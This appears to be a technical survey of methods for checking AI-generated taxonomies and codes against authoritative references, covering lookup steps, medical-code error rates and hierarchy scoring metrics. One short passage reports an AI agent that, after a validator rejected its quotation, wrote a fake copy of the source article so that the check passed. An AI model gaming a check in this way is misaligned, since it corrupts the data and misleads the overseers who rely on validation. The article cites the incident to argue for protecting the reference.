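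Marín tested this on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions, each with a true answer and a common misconception. Similarity between question and answer had an AUROC of 0.365, so false answers usually scored higher than true ones. A method based on the direction from question to answer scored 0.535, close to chance, and an NLI model scored 0.311. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731, but Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers are longer and more cautious.

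Existing tests can overstate how well embedding similarity detects false answers. On HaluEval, a benchmark whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request, embedding similarity picked out 88% to 97% of them, depending on the embedding model. On 212 false answers that one person wrote from memory, it picked out only 69% to 78%. The rate was 87.8% for questions about how the world works but 56.9% for technical subjects where answers follow a fixed template. The exact figures may not hold for answers written by other people, and Marín has no formal proof that the limitation applies to every embedding model of this type.

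Taxonomies resemble the template case, since every link has the form "X is a kind of Y". "The Angora is a dairy goat" differs from a true sentence by one breed name, so its embedding is likely to look normal. An embedding check is more likely to catch "slalom" in a hierarchy of goats, because the word comes from a different subject.

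## Looking up generated items in an authoritative source

A checker needs a source outside the model to catch an error the model makes every time, such as placing "Angora" under "dairy goats". An expert reference can show whether a node exists and whether it is a kind of its parent.

### One node, step by step

Suppose the reference is a database of animal breeds that sorts goats by their main use. The lookup for "Angora" has six steps:

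1. Choose the reference and record its version and date.
2. Normalize the name by removing differences that carry no meaning, such as capitals, extra spaces and plural endings. "Angoras" becomes "angora".
3. Retrieve candidates. Search the reference's names and listed synonyms first, then try an approximate search. "Angora" brings up a goat, a rabbit and a cat.
4. Decide whether any candidate is the same thing, with "none of these" as a possible answer. The root of the hierarchy, "goats", rules out the rabbit and the cat.
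5. Collect the ancestors of the matched entry and look for the generated parent among them. The Angora goat's ancestors are "fiber goats" and "goats", but not "dairy goats".
6. Record each claim as confirmed, contradicted or unmatched.

The lookup confirms that the Angora exists. It contradicts the link to "dairy goats" only if the database gives each breed a single main use. If a breed can have several main uses, the link is missing from the database and counts as unmatched. Step 4 finds no candidate for "Lake Thun Longhair", so the whole node is unmatched, but this does not yet show that it is false.

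Step 4 should not rely on the generated parent, because step 5 tests the link to that parent. A checker who accepted only dairy breeds as candidates would reject the right Angora and wrongly record the breed as missing.

A poor choice of reference can make correct answers look wrong. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared models' medical codes with those in expert plans for drug studies and counted 364 errors. In 268 cases, the model had left out a code. Of the other 96 errors, 62 were codes from a different coding system than the reference used, nearly all of them well-formed codes from SNOMED CT or RxNorm, a drug vocabulary. Only 5 were malformed or nonexistent.

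A lookup can also miss a real code if it searches the wrong edition. National health services and companies publish their own extensions of SNOMED CT, and Born and colleagues found codes from as many as eight extensions in GPT-5.2's output. A lookup in the US edition, for example, may not find a code from the British extension.

It is also useful to record why a lookup failed. The existence check in *From Fluent Text to Ontology-Compatible Definitions* distinguishes text the program could not parse, relations it could not find, and objects it could not find. The paper's overall error rate combines all three, so a formatting fault counts the same as an invented term.

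An ancestor test checks only an item's type, so it cannot catch a wrong value of the right type, such as Austria given as the Saanen's country of origin. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) tested this kind of check on database queries written by AI agents. Checking against a curated ontology caught none of the deliberate changes of meaning and few of the swaps between items of the same type.

### Synonyms, homonyms and thresholds

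A lookup gives a false alarm when it fails to find something the reference contains, and it misses an error when it matches a bad item to a real entry.

In *Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification*, Hamed and Rocha (2026) prompted GPT-4 models for diseases with related drugs, genes and symptoms, then searched biomedical ontologies for the exact names and listed synonyms. The search found 97% to 98% of the diseases and 91% of the drugs, but only 40% to 64% of the symptoms. Synonyms caused most of the false alarms, in which the search missed a valid term. The models often used everyday wording where the Symptom Ontology has a clinical term, and its synonym lists did not cover enough of that wording.

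Hamed and Rocha then tried matching by meaning. For each of 10,000 generated symptoms, a program retrieved the 30 ontology terms with the most similar embeddings. Seven small open models each picked the best match, and the term with the most votes won. Every symptom received a match. At least four models agreed on 77% of them, and two or three agreed on the rest. These examples come from the second group:

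| Generated symptom | Matched term |
|---|---|
| Pulmonary hemorrhage | Bronchopulmonary bleeding |
| Unilateral lymphadenopathy | Lymphadenopathy |
| Copper deposition | Caseation |
| Copper glycosylation deficit | Memory impairment |
| Copper-coloredwillappearinjson | Darkening of skin |

The first match is reasonable, and the second drops a detail. Caseation is a kind of tissue death typical of tuberculosis and has nothing to do with copper. The last "symptom" is a garbled string. Hamed and Rocha consider these matches correct and report that the workflow reduced hallucination to zero. But the model is prompted to pick the best of 30 candidates, so even an invented symptom gets a match. The 100% match rate therefore isn't evidence that the symptoms are real. The matches with four or more votes are probably better, and reviewers could at least use the vote count to decide which matches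 need a second look.

Homonyms also cause lookups to miss errors. If a model lists "Jersey" as a dairy goat, a search for the name finds a well-known breed of dairy cattle.

An approximate search also needs a similarity threshold. One simple measure divides the number of words two names share by the number of distinct words in both:

| Names | Same breed? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "Saanen" and "Saanen goat" | Yes | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
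| "American Alpine dairy goat" and "British Alpine dairy goat" | No | 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 |

No threshold gets both pairs right. A threshold of 0.55 gets both wrong, lowering it to 0.50 accepts the Saanen match but also the false Alpine one, and raising it above 0.60 rejects both. Embeddings would give different scores, but they face the same trade-off and have the limits described earlier. It is safer to use the threshold only to collect candidates, and then decide using descriptions or a human check.

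### Codes that do not exist and codes that mean something else

Identifiers avoid the problem of synonyms, but a model can get them wrong in two ways. It can invent a code, such as GO:9999999, which looks like a Gene Ontology code but has no entry in the ontology. Searching for the code reveals this error. A model can also use a real code for the wrong term. HP:0001324 means "Muscle weakness" in the Human Phenotype Ontology, so if a model uses it for "Hypotonia" (low muscle tone), a search will find the code, and only comparing the labels will reveal the error.

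AI4Curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant* recommends that the model supply a label with every code. A program first checks the format, then whether the code exists, and then whether the label matches the official one. For SNOMED CT, the check digit exposes most invented codes before any search. A tool from the Gene Ontology project also uses labels as a kind of checksum to catch mistyped and invented codes.

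A validator from LinkML, a project that develops a language for describing data, also checks a term's ancestors. It rejects GO:0005634 in a field for biological processes because the code stands for the cell nucleus, which is a part of the cell rather than a process.

*Agentic Biomedical Curation* describes a knowledge base of more than 1,600 disorders that combines these checks. AI agents draft the entries, and a program compares every code and label with a saved copy of the ontology. The label must match exactly, but a separate field allows freer wording, so curators can keep a useful synonym without causing a false alarm. The paper describes a plan to measure how many errors each check catches but does not yet give results.

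A code can match its label and still not fit the case. If a patient's notes describe low muscle tone and the model returns HP:0001324 with the label "Muscle weakness", the code and label agree but both are wrong, so someone still has to compare them with the notes.

The existence check can also fail for technical reasons. *Measuring the Installed Base* (2026) found that the European Union's server for official vocabularies reports success for any code in the right format. It returns a 16,063-byte file for the health theme, "HEAL", and a valid but empty 170-byte file for a code that nobody has defined. A program that checks only for the success message accepts both. The EU defines 14 data themes, but the European data portal contained 22 others, attached to 1,238 datasets. For 806 of those datasets, the theme was the word "undefined".

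The generator also must not be able to change the reference it is checked against. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* describes an incident in which a validator rejected an agent's quotation because it did not appear in the saved copy of the cited article. The agent had instructions to resolve the failure, so it wrote a fake copy that contained the quotation, and the check passed.

### Error rates for medical and biological codes

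Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often models produce the right code. Hier and Platt asked models for the identifiers of nearly all the terms in the Human Phenotype Ontology and of the cell parts in the Gene Ontology. The figures from Born and colleagues are for the runs in which the models received the exact terms to code. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) tested GPT-4 on ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* used the American version of ICD-10.

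| Codes | Model | Right | Nonexistent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Phenotype Ontology | GPT-4o | 8.8% | Not given | Hier and Platt |
| Human Phenotype Ontology | Llama 3.1 405B | 9.3% | Not given | Hier and Platt |
| Gene Ontology, cell parts | GPT-4o | 17.8% | Not given | Hier and Platt |
| Gene Ontology, cell parts | Llama 3.1 405B | 16.7% | Not given | Hier and Platt |
| SNOMED CT | GPT-5.2 | 30% | 14% | Born and colleagues |
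| SNOMED CT | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 19% | Born and colleagues |
| SNOMED CT | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 14% | Born and colleagues |
| ICD-10 | GPT-4, temperature 0 | Not given | 9% | *Hybrid-Code v2* |
| ICD-10 | GPT-4, temperature 0.7 | Not given | 18% | *Hybrid-Code v2* |
| ICD-10-CM, broad categories | Llama 3.3 70B | 59% | Not given | *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms* |
| ICD-10-CM, broad categories | gpt-oss-120B | 90% | Not given | *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms* |

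The tasks differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the models. The last two rows compare only the first three characters of each code, so shortness of breath (R06.02) and wheezing (R06.2) count as the same answer. The ontology tests include thousands of rarely used terms. About 40% of the Human Phenotype Ontology terms had never been used to describe a disease in the standard annotations, and the models gave the right identifier for only 0.3% of these.

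The choice of terms has a large effect on accuracy. In *From Memorization to Generalization*, GPT-4o gave the right Gene Ontology identifier for 35.6% of terms, twice its score in Hier and Platt's test. The paper's sample came from a smaller set of 1,839 terms and was balanced between common and rare identifiers.

Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept is and how often models invent a code for it. They counted how often concepts occur in hospital notes, which rarely print the codes, so a model may have read about a common blood test thousands of times without seeing its SNOMED CT number. The result may therefore be consistent with Hier and Platt's finding that exposure to an identifier best predicts success.

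Asking the model what a code means is no substitute for looking it up. In *From Memorization to Generalization*, GPT-4o named the right term for only 0.2% of the Human Phenotype Ontology identifiers it received.

### Supplying the reference during generation

One way to avoid these errors is to ask the model only for names and have a program look up the codes. *MSeqDR PMD-VR*, which describes a registry of mitochondrial disease cases, reports a case where a model chose the correct Human Phenotype Ontology terms but attached wrong identifiers to some of them. A program could have copied the identifiers from the ontology. It would still have to match the model's names to the ontology's terms, but that is easier than having the model recall the codes.

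Another way is to put part of the reference in the prompt. Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, using 100 reports of brain tumor operations at a German hospital. GPT-5 had to list the billing codes for each operation, and a report counted as correct only if all the required codes were right. They classed both nonexistent codes and real codes that GPT-5 misused as hallucinations.

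| Material supplied | Correct reports | Mistakes | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 132 | 105 |
| Official catalogue of codes | 44 | 78 | 51 |
| Coding rules for this kind of operation | 79 | 21 | 8 |
| Phrases from earlier reports, with their codes | 70 | 35 | 2 |
| All three | 86 | 14 | 6 |

The 662-page catalogue halved the hallucinations but did not increase the number of correct reports. Lehmann and colleagues suggest this is because the catalogue describes the codes without explaining when to use them, whereas the rules and examples do. The example phrases and correct answers came from the same hospital as the test reports, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. The study also has a small inconsistency, since the first two rows each list 66 incorrect reports, but 44 correct reports out of 100 would leave 56.

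When Born and colleagues supplied a shorter list of five candidates per term, invented codes nearly disappeared and the share of retired codes fell below 1%, but only 16% to 20% of the answers counted as correct. The right code may often have been missing from such a short list, especially for abbreviations such as "MCV".

Born and colleagues contrast this with a precision of 68% to 72% when the models found and coded the terms from memory. The comparison is doubtful because GPT-5.2 scored 72% in that test but got only 30% of the codes right when it was given the exact terms, which should have been easier. The 72% probably measures whether the model found the right terms, regardless of their codes. The candidate lists raised GPT-5.2 from 5% to 12% on a different score, based on the overlap between the text that the model and the reference assign to each concept.

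Giving a model candidate entries can also encourage it to choose one when it should decline. *Large language models as medical code selectors* tested 33 models by giving them search results from a classification used in primary care. Most of the models invented almost no codes, and 28 reached an F1 above 0.8. But the models rarely declined to choose, and some selected a code even for an unintelligible phrase. A fake breed in a taxonomy could acquire a real identifier in the same way, which would make it harder to detect than an unmatched name. The prompt should therefore include "none of these" as an option.

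Giving the model the reference also changes what a later comparison measures. If the prompt contains the breed registry, a high match rate mainly shows that the model copied the registry correctly.

### GPT-4.1-mini against a thesaurus, Wikidata and citation records

*Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Boudourides, 2026) used item-level matching to study larger structures. It defines structural hallucination as a mismatch between the relations in generated material and those in a documented source. This mismatch can occur even when each statement looks plausible by itself, for example when a model makes a minor concept central or links real authors to the wrong influences.

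He prompted GPT-4.1-mini to reconstruct records from three sources, with one answer per record or batch at temperature 0. A generated value u matches a reference value v if three conditions hold:

match(u, v) = same record AND same field AND equivalent values

The definition of "equivalent" depends on the source. For Wikidata, two values are equivalent if one contains the other or if they share at least 60% of the longer value's parts. For example, Wikidata gives the birth date of the German philosopher Kuno Fischer as 1824-07-23, and the model gave 1824-04-22. Both are birth dates in the same record, so the first two conditions hold. But the dates share only the year, which is one part of three and below 60%. The program therefore counts one wrong value and one missing value, then looks for the generated date in DBpedia. If DBpedia does not have it either, the date counts as a hallucination.

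The rule can also accept wrong values. A birth date with the right year and month but the wrong day passes because two of its three parts match. "York" would also pass as a birthplace if the reference has "New York", because one name contains the other.

#### Roget's Thesaurus

The first source is the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus*, which groups words under about 1,000 headings called heads. Boudourides sampled 30 heads and prompted the model for the nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and cross-references under each. For this source, only identical strings counted as matches.

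| Field | Generated | Matched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 375 | 121 | 32% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Verbs | 260 | 53 | 20% | 9% | 0.12 |
| Adjectives | 286 | 74 | 26% | 11% | 0.15 |
| Adverbs | 154 | 15 | 10% | 6% | 0.07 |
| Cross-references | 104 | 8 | 8% | 11% | 0.09 |

Recall was low partly because the prompt limited each list to 10 to 20 items, while the average head contains 92 words. Even a perfect answer could have recovered only 40% of the nouns, for an F1 of 0.57. The limit does not affect precision, which was also low.

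Precision can be low even when the generated words are reasonable, because exact matching counts a word as an error if the 1911 list does not contain it in that form. Under "Brown", seven of the twelve generated words matched, and the other five included "hazel" and "mahogany", which are good names for shades of brown. The generated words also fit their headings. Their average overlap was 8.1% with the right head and 0.05% with the other 29 heads.

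Boudourides also turned both versions into networks of heads and words. The networks shared 305 of 3,469 distinct nodes, and 71% of the generated nodes had no counterpart in Roget. The networks had a similar overall shape, but he points out that this is largely because the prompt required the same lists for every head. The test is therefore better evidence of which words the model listed than of how it arranged them. The cross-references are the clearest evidence about structure. For "Permission", Roget refers only to "Consent", while the model listed "Law", "Authority", "Power" and "Consent".

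"Dextrality" was the only head with no match. In Roget it covers right-handedness and the right side, with words such as "starboard", but the model listed words for manual skill, such as "deftness" and "nimble". Boudourides calls this replacement of historical meanings with current ones "ontological drift", a term he takes from earlier work on how classifications change. Unlike domain drift, it can happen in a single step. He suggests that the model favors present-day usage because that usage is more common in its training data, but he did not test this.

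Boudourides's most striking evidence is that the model recovered none of the 262 words that the 1911 edition marks as obsolete, compared with 10.8% of the others. This zero may be an artifact, because the edition marks obsolete words with a dagger and the main matching procedure leaves it attached. A generated "fuscous" would not match "fuscous†". Boudourides does not mention removing the daggers for this count.

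He recalculated the F1 scores without daggers and trailing punctuation, and they rose by up to 0.012, which is about 17 more matches. If all 17 were obsolete words, the model recovered about 6% of the obsolete words, still below 10.8%. The bias toward current words may therefore be real, but the figure of zero is uncertain. A second comparison supports a smaller effect, since the median missed word occurs about 2.2 times per million words in present-day English and the median recovered word occurs about 3.6 times.

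#### Philosophers in Wikidata

The second test covered 1,527 philosophers born between 1800 and 1850. The model received 20 names at a time and could leave a field empty if it had no answer.

| Field | Values generated | F1 | In neither Wikidata nor DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 1,085 | 0.21 | 73% |
| Death date | 1,076 | 0.22 | 73% |
| Place of birth | 1,134 | 0.14 | 80% |
| Citizenship | 1,204 | 0.59 | 40% |
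| Influenced by | 424 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Field of work | 1,930 | 0.24 | 80% |

The birth dates are the strongest evidence of error, because a person has only one. The model left that field empty for 442 philosophers, and most of the dates it did give were unsupported. Requiring exact matches lowers the F1 for birth dates to 0.15. Some false alarms are still possible, for example because Wikidata's query results show a date known only to the year as January 1, which a correct full date would fail to match.

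The 90% for influences is much weaker evidence. Wikidata lists no influences for Fischer, so the model's answers, Hegel and Kant, both count as wrong values. But Fischer was a Hegelian who wrote extensively about Kant. For Carl Stumpf, Wikidata lists Bernard Bolzano and the model gave Franz Brentano. Stumpf studied under Brentano, so the model's answer is a good one.

The second lookup did little to correct such cases. DBpedia confirmed between 5 and 60 of the unmatched values in each field, including 7 of 794 death dates. It draws on Wikipedia, which may say little about obscure philosophers. Boudourides no longer has DBpedia's individual responses, so nobody can check from his data whether Brentano was among the values it confirmed. He states that a mismatch with the reference does not prove a value false, so his name for the last column, "hallucination rate", is too strong.

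#### Citations

The third test used 50 publications about COVID-19 and 638 records of works that cite them, from the Dimensions database. The prompt asked for up to 20 citing works per publication, enough to cover all those in the reference. GPT-4.1-mini returned 53 works, for only 14 of the publications, and none matched the reference.

Some of the 638 were probably published too late to be in GPT-4.1-mini's training data. Boudourides names two of the citing articles, and their identifiers suggest that they date from 2025 and 2026. A generated work could also be real but missing from the reference.

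The model supplied a DOI, the standard identifier for a publication, for 12 of the 50 publications and left the rest empty. All 12 were wrong. Eight did not lead to any publication, and four belonged to other publications, so checking only whether each DOI exists would have missed those four errors.

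## Scoring a whole hierarchy against an expert one

Scores for whole hierarchies measure how closely a generated hierarchy resembles the expert one by comparing all their nodes or links at once. They reveal gaps that looking up nodes one at a time misses. For example, every breed in a generated hierarchy can be real, and every parent correct, while all the levels between the root and the breeds are missing. Most of these scores are forms of precision, recall and F1, but they differ in what they count and in how they treat differences in wording.

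### Nodes, links and ancestor pairs

Suppose the expert hierarchy is:

- goats
  - dairy goats
    - Saanen
  - fiber goats
    - Angora

The generated hierarchy puts both breeds directly under the root:

- goats
  - Saanen
  - Angora

The simplest score counts shared nodes. All three generated nodes are in the expert hierarchy, so node precision is 3 ÷ 3 = 1. The expert hierarchy has five nodes, so node recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. These figures would be the same if the model had put "goats" under "Saanen".

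A stricter score counts direct links between parent and child. The expert hierarchy has four such links and the generated one has two, with none in common. Link precision and link recall are therefore both 0, even though every Saanen and every Angora is a goat.

Counting ancestor pairs avoids this problem. An ancestor pair consists of a node and any node above it, so the pairs include every is-a claim that follows from transitivity. The expert hierarchy has six:

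- (dairy goats, goats)
- (fiber goats, goats)
- (Saanen, dairy goats)
- (Saanen, goats)
- (Angora, fiber goats)
- (Angora, goats)

The generated hierarchy has only (Saanen, goats) and (Angora, goats), and both are correct. Ancestor-pair precision is therefore 2 ÷ 2 = 1, recall is 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33, and F1 is 0.5. These scores better describe the generated hierarchy, which is correct but incomplete.

Ancestor pairs give more weight to deep branches, because a node four levels below the root belongs to four pairs and a node one level below it belongs to one. Taxonomic precision and recall give each shared node equal weight instead. For each node c that occurs in both hierarchies, a program collects its relatives, meaning the ancestors and descendants of c that also occur in both. It then calculates:

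taxonomic precision at c = relatives that agree ÷ relatives in the generated hierarchy

taxonomic recall at c = relatives that agree ÷ relatives in the expert hierarchy

The final scores are the averages over all shared nodes. In the example, the three shared nodes, "goats", "Saanen" and "Angora", have the same relatives in both hierarchies, so taxonomic precision and recall are both 1. The missing headings have no effect because the measure uses only shared nodes.

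This restriction keeps arrangement errors separate from omissions. If the program counted all relatives, the two missing headings would lower taxonomic recall to 0.5 as well as lowering node recall. To combine both kinds of error in one figure, a researcher can take the harmonic mean of taxonomic F1 and node recall, which here is 2 × 1 × 0.6 ÷ (1 + 0.6) = 0.75.

### Which faults the scores reveal

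The table applies the same four scores to five faulty versions of the goat hierarchy. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Change to the expert hierarchy | Nodes | Direct links | Ancestor pairs | Taxonomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both middle headings missing | 1.00, 0.60 | 0, 0 | 1.00, 0.33 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| "Saanen" moved up beside "dairy goats" | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.00, 0.83 | 1.00, 0.80 |
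| "Angora" moved under "dairy goats" | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.83, 0.83 | 0.83, 0.80 |
| "Lake Thun Longhair" added under "dairy goats" | 0.83, 1.00 | 0.80, 1.00 | 0.75, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| "Alpine", "Alpine skiing" and "slalom" added as a chain under "dairy goats" | 0.63, 1.00 | 0.57, 1.00 | 0.40, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

Moving "Saanen" up creates an uneven level, and moving "Angora" creates a false is-a link. Both moves get the same direct-link scores, but ancestor-pair precision stays at 1 unless a link is false.

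The invented breed lowers every kind of precision except taxonomic precision, which excludes it because it is not in the expert hierarchy. Adding "Toggenburg", a real dairy breed, instead would give the same figures in that row. None of these scores measures hallucination directly, because they treat all unmatched items alike, whether invented or real.

Domain drift has the largest effect on ancestor-pair precision, because each further node in the chain adds more unmatched pairs than the one before, for a total of nine. This score does not show that the drift starts at "Alpine skiing", or that "Alpine" is a real goat breed. The ancestor test described earlier is better for locating where the drift starts.

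Uneven detail can also come from nodes the experts left out, such as "Saanen does in their second lactation", which these scores treat exactly like an invented breed.

### Allowing for different wording

All these scores are too low when the model uses synonyms, because they match names exactly. *End-to-End Ontology Learning with Large Language Models* (Lo, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed three scores that compare embeddings instead.

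Fuzzy F1 compares direct links. A generated link matches an expert link if the cosine similarity between the two parents and the similarity between the two children both exceed a threshold t:

fuzzy precision = generated links with a match ÷ all generated links

fuzzy recall = expert links with a match ÷ all expert links

Lo and colleagues set the threshold t at 0.436, the median similarity between synonyms in WordNet. Half of those synonym pairs therefore score no higher than t, but many pairs of names that are related without being synonyms probably score above it.

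In the example with the missing headings, suppose the similarity is 0.8 between "goats" and "dairy goats", 0.7 between "goats" and "fiber goats", and 0.5 between each breed and its heading. The generated link from "goats" to "Saanen" then matches two expert links, the one from "goats" to "dairy goats" and the one from "dairy goats" to "Saanen". The generated link from "goats" to "Angora" likewise matches the two expert links that involve "fiber goats". Every link in both hierarchies has a match, so fuzzy F1 is 1, although the generated hierarchy is missing a whole level and exact link F1 is 0.

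Continuous F1 prevents one link from matching several others. The program pairs generated links with expert links one to one. It scores each pair by the lower of its two similarities and chooses the pairing with the highest total:

continuous precision = total similarity ÷ generated links = (0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.75

continuous recall = total similarity ÷ expert links = (0.8 + 0.7) ÷ 4 = 0.375

The resulting F1 is 0.5, which reflects the missing level.

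Graph F1 compares nodes along with their neighbors. It first mixes each node's vector with those of nodes up to two links away, so "Jersey" among goat breeds gets a different vector from "Jersey" among cattle breeds. It then pairs generated nodes with expert nodes one to one and divides the total similarity of the pairs by the number of generated nodes to get precision, and by the number of expert nodes to get recall.

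All three scores have the limits of embeddings described earlier. For example, placing "Angora" under "dairy goats" may score nearly as high as placing it under "fiber goats".

Lo and colleagues tried the scores on hierarchies generated with Mistral 7B. They trained the model to read a document and write the paths from the root to the document's categories. A program combined the paths from all the documents and removed the less frequent links. The reference was the 13,886 concepts and 28,375 links at the top of Wikipedia's category system, split into training and test parts that overlap somewhat.

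They also included a baseline that copies the training part of the hierarchy. The last column of the table gives the motif distance, which ignores names and compares how often each arrangement of three nodes occurs. A lower distance is better.

| Method | Exact link F1 | Fuzzy F1 | Continuous F1 | Graph F1 | Motif distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the training part | 0.134 | 0.837 | 0.314 | 0.419 | 0.063 |
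| Mistral 7B, prompt only | 0.007 | 0.871 | 0.455 | 0.639 | 0.341 |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.124 | 0.884 | 0.470 | 0.588 | 0.050 |
| Mistral 7B, adjusted fine-tuning | 0.093 | 0.915 | 0.500 | 0.644 | 0.080 |

The adjusted version reduces the weight of links that occur often in training, because the model otherwise tends to memorize the broad categories near the root. This version scores best on all three embedding measures, but the copy has the best exact link F1.

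The copy also reaches a fuzzy F1 of 0.837 without generating anything, so a fuzzy F1 of 0.9 on this test is much less impressive than it sounds. Graph F1 has the same problem. On the subject categories of arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, a copy of the training part shared no exact links with the test part but still scored 0.525. That was higher than Mistral's scores with prompts alone (0.385 to 0.433), though lower than its score after adjusted fine-tuning (0.633).

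Lo and colleagues examined the arXiv pairings and considered them good evidence that the scores capture meaning. For example, the program paired "Life Sciences" with "Quantitative Biology" and "Economics" with "Quantitative Finance". Both pairs are sensible, but economics covers much more than finance. A hierarchy can receive most of the credit for such a pair even though it describes a different field.

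### Comparing models with survey articles

Embedding scores and human ratings are two ways to compare a generated taxonomy with an expert one. Lahiri, Hou and Sanyal (2025), in *TAXOALIGN*, used both on taxonomies of computer science research. They extracted 460 reference taxonomies from the section headings of articles in *ACM Computing Surveys*, 400 for training and 60 for testing, and took another 80 test taxonomies from conference surveys.

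Their program drops general headings such as "Introduction" and treats the rest as the experts' taxonomy. They checked the extracted paths against taxonomies they built by hand for ten articles, and found a precision of 84% and a recall of 94%. All ten articles contained explicit taxonomies, so headings may be less reliable in other articles. A heading and its subheading also don't always form an is-a link. One reference taxonomy puts "Datasets and Evaluation Metrics" under "Human Image Generation", but a dataset is not a kind of image generation.

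TaxoAlign, the method they tested, receives the title of a survey and the papers it cites. A small model extracts relevant passages from the papers, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B writes a taxonomy from them, and GPT-4o-mini corrects and extends it. The main comparison was with AutoSurvey, which has a model outline several groups of papers and then merge the outlines. These are results from the 60 journal surveys:

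| Method | Links, relative to the expert taxonomy | Expert noun phrases recovered | GPT-4.1 rating, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 8B, title only | 1.43 | 13.7% | 2.08 |
| Tülu 8B, title and extracted passages | 6.11 | 22.0% | 2.43 |
| AutoSurvey with GPT-4o-mini | 4.47 | 19.8% | 2.43 |
| TaxoAlign | 1.67 | 18.7% | 2.50 |

Lahiri and colleagues call the first measure the "average degree score" and use it to judge structure. A node's degree is the number of links attached to it. But their formula divides the sum of the degrees in one tree by the sum in the other, and each link adds 2 to the sum. The score therefore reduces to:

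(generated nodes − 1) ÷ (expert nodes − 1)

This measure depends only on a hierarchy's size, so a chain of five nodes and a root with four children both score a perfect 1 against the expert goat hierarchy. It is still useful for showing that AutoSurvey's taxonomies had more than four times as many links as the experts'. Recall of noun phrases, by contrast, favors larger taxonomies, because they have more chances to include a phrase that the experts used.

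Another of their scores lists each hierarchy's nodes level by level and compares the two lists as text. It can miss a false link. For example, moving "Angora" from "fiber goats" to "dairy goats" leaves the list as "goats, dairy goats, fiber goats, Saanen, Angora", so the score does not change.

Human ratings separated the two methods more clearly than GPT-4.1's did. Three annotators rated 20 taxonomies from each method against the expert versions on a scale of 1 to 5. TaxoAlign averaged 3.17 for structure and 2.62 for content, compared with 2.17 and 2.25 for AutoSurvey. The rank correlation between GPT-4.1's ratings and the annotators' was 0.53. Lahiri and colleagues call this strong, but a correlation of this size still allows many disagreements about individual taxonomies.

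None of the ratings was high, which means the generated taxonomies differed considerably from the experts'. But they were not necessarily poor, since even two people who organized the same papers in *TaxoBench* agreed only weakly.

### Predicting links between known concepts

In some tests, the model receives the concepts and only has to link them. The LLMs4OL 2025 challenge, a competition in building ontologies with language models, included such a task on eight ontologies. Entrants could not invent concepts or leave the domain, so their scores depend only on how they arranged the given concepts.

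*Alexbek at LLMs4OL 2025 Tasks A, B, and C* (Beliaeva and Rahmatullaev, 2025) reproduces the leaderboard from July 16, 2025, which may differ from the final results. The best F1 ranged from 0.12 on FoodOn, a food ontology, to 0.66 on MatOnto, a materials ontology. The best of only two entries on the Human Disease Ontology scored 0.18.

Their own system ranked first on four of the eight ontologies, including FoodOn and the Human Disease Ontology. It uses a small embedding model to convert each concept's name into a vector, and an added layer scores every possible child-parent pair. Because the system does not generate text, low scores from it are weak evidence of how well a chatbot would arrange the same concepts. According to *LLMs4OL 2025 Overview* (2025), the best results across the challenge came from hybrids that combined commercial language models with domain-adapted embeddings and fine-tuning.

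Scores of this kind depend heavily on the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, there are 9,900 possible child-parent pairs. If each concept has about one parent, roughly 100 of these pairs are true links. A system that finds all the true links and wrongly accepts 0.1% of the other pairs adds about 10 false links, for a precision of 91%. With 1,000 concepts, there are 999,000 pairs and about 1,000 true links. The same error rate adds about 1,000 false links, and precision falls to 50%.

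One version of Beliaeva and Rahmatullaev's system had an F1 of 0.53 on FoodOn during validation but only 0.02 on the test. This may be partly because the validation set contained a fifth of the training concepts, so there were far fewer wrong combinations to reject. Beliaeva and Rahmatullaev suggest another cause, a difference between the training and test data.

The cutoff for accepting a link also affects the score. On OBI, an ontology of biomedical investigations, one trained system got an F1 of 0.08 with the cutoff that had worked best in validation. It got 0.29 with a cutoff chosen so that the output would have about the same density of links as the training data. The second cutoff lowered precision from 51% to 36% but raised recall from 4% to 25%.

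### Searching an entire ontology

*OntoLearner* tests links on 26 ontologies, with all of an ontology's classes as candidates. Its best-known result is the recall of embedding models used to search for a concept's parents. The 15 candidates closest to a concept included only 9% to 37% of the correct parents. No language model had generated or judged anything at that stage.

The search's average recall with the Qwen3 8B embedding model rose from 33.8% to 47.7% when a language model first suggested likely parents for each concept.

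In a separate test, the same embedding model selected the candidates and 12 open language models decided which of them were real parents. The language models could not choose a parent missing from the candidates, which limited the final score. On the Gene Ontology, the 15 closest candidates included only 23% of the correct parents. A language model given those 15 that judged every one correctly would have had 100% precision and 23% recall, for an F1 of 37%.

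The actual scores on the Gene Ontology were much lower, at 2% to 11%. Qwen3-14B scored highest, at 10.8%, but it scored 78.4% on 260 pairs that the researchers had selected from the same ontology. The first score is lower because the model had to find the parents among tens of thousands of classes rather than judge a small set of prepared pairs.

### Why results from different tests are not comparable

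The tests described so far differ in what the system receives and what the score counts:

| Test | What the system receives | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues, Wikipedia | Documents | Direct links with identical names | F1 of 9.3% |
| Lo and colleagues, Wikipedia | Documents | Direct links with similar names | F1 of 91.5% |
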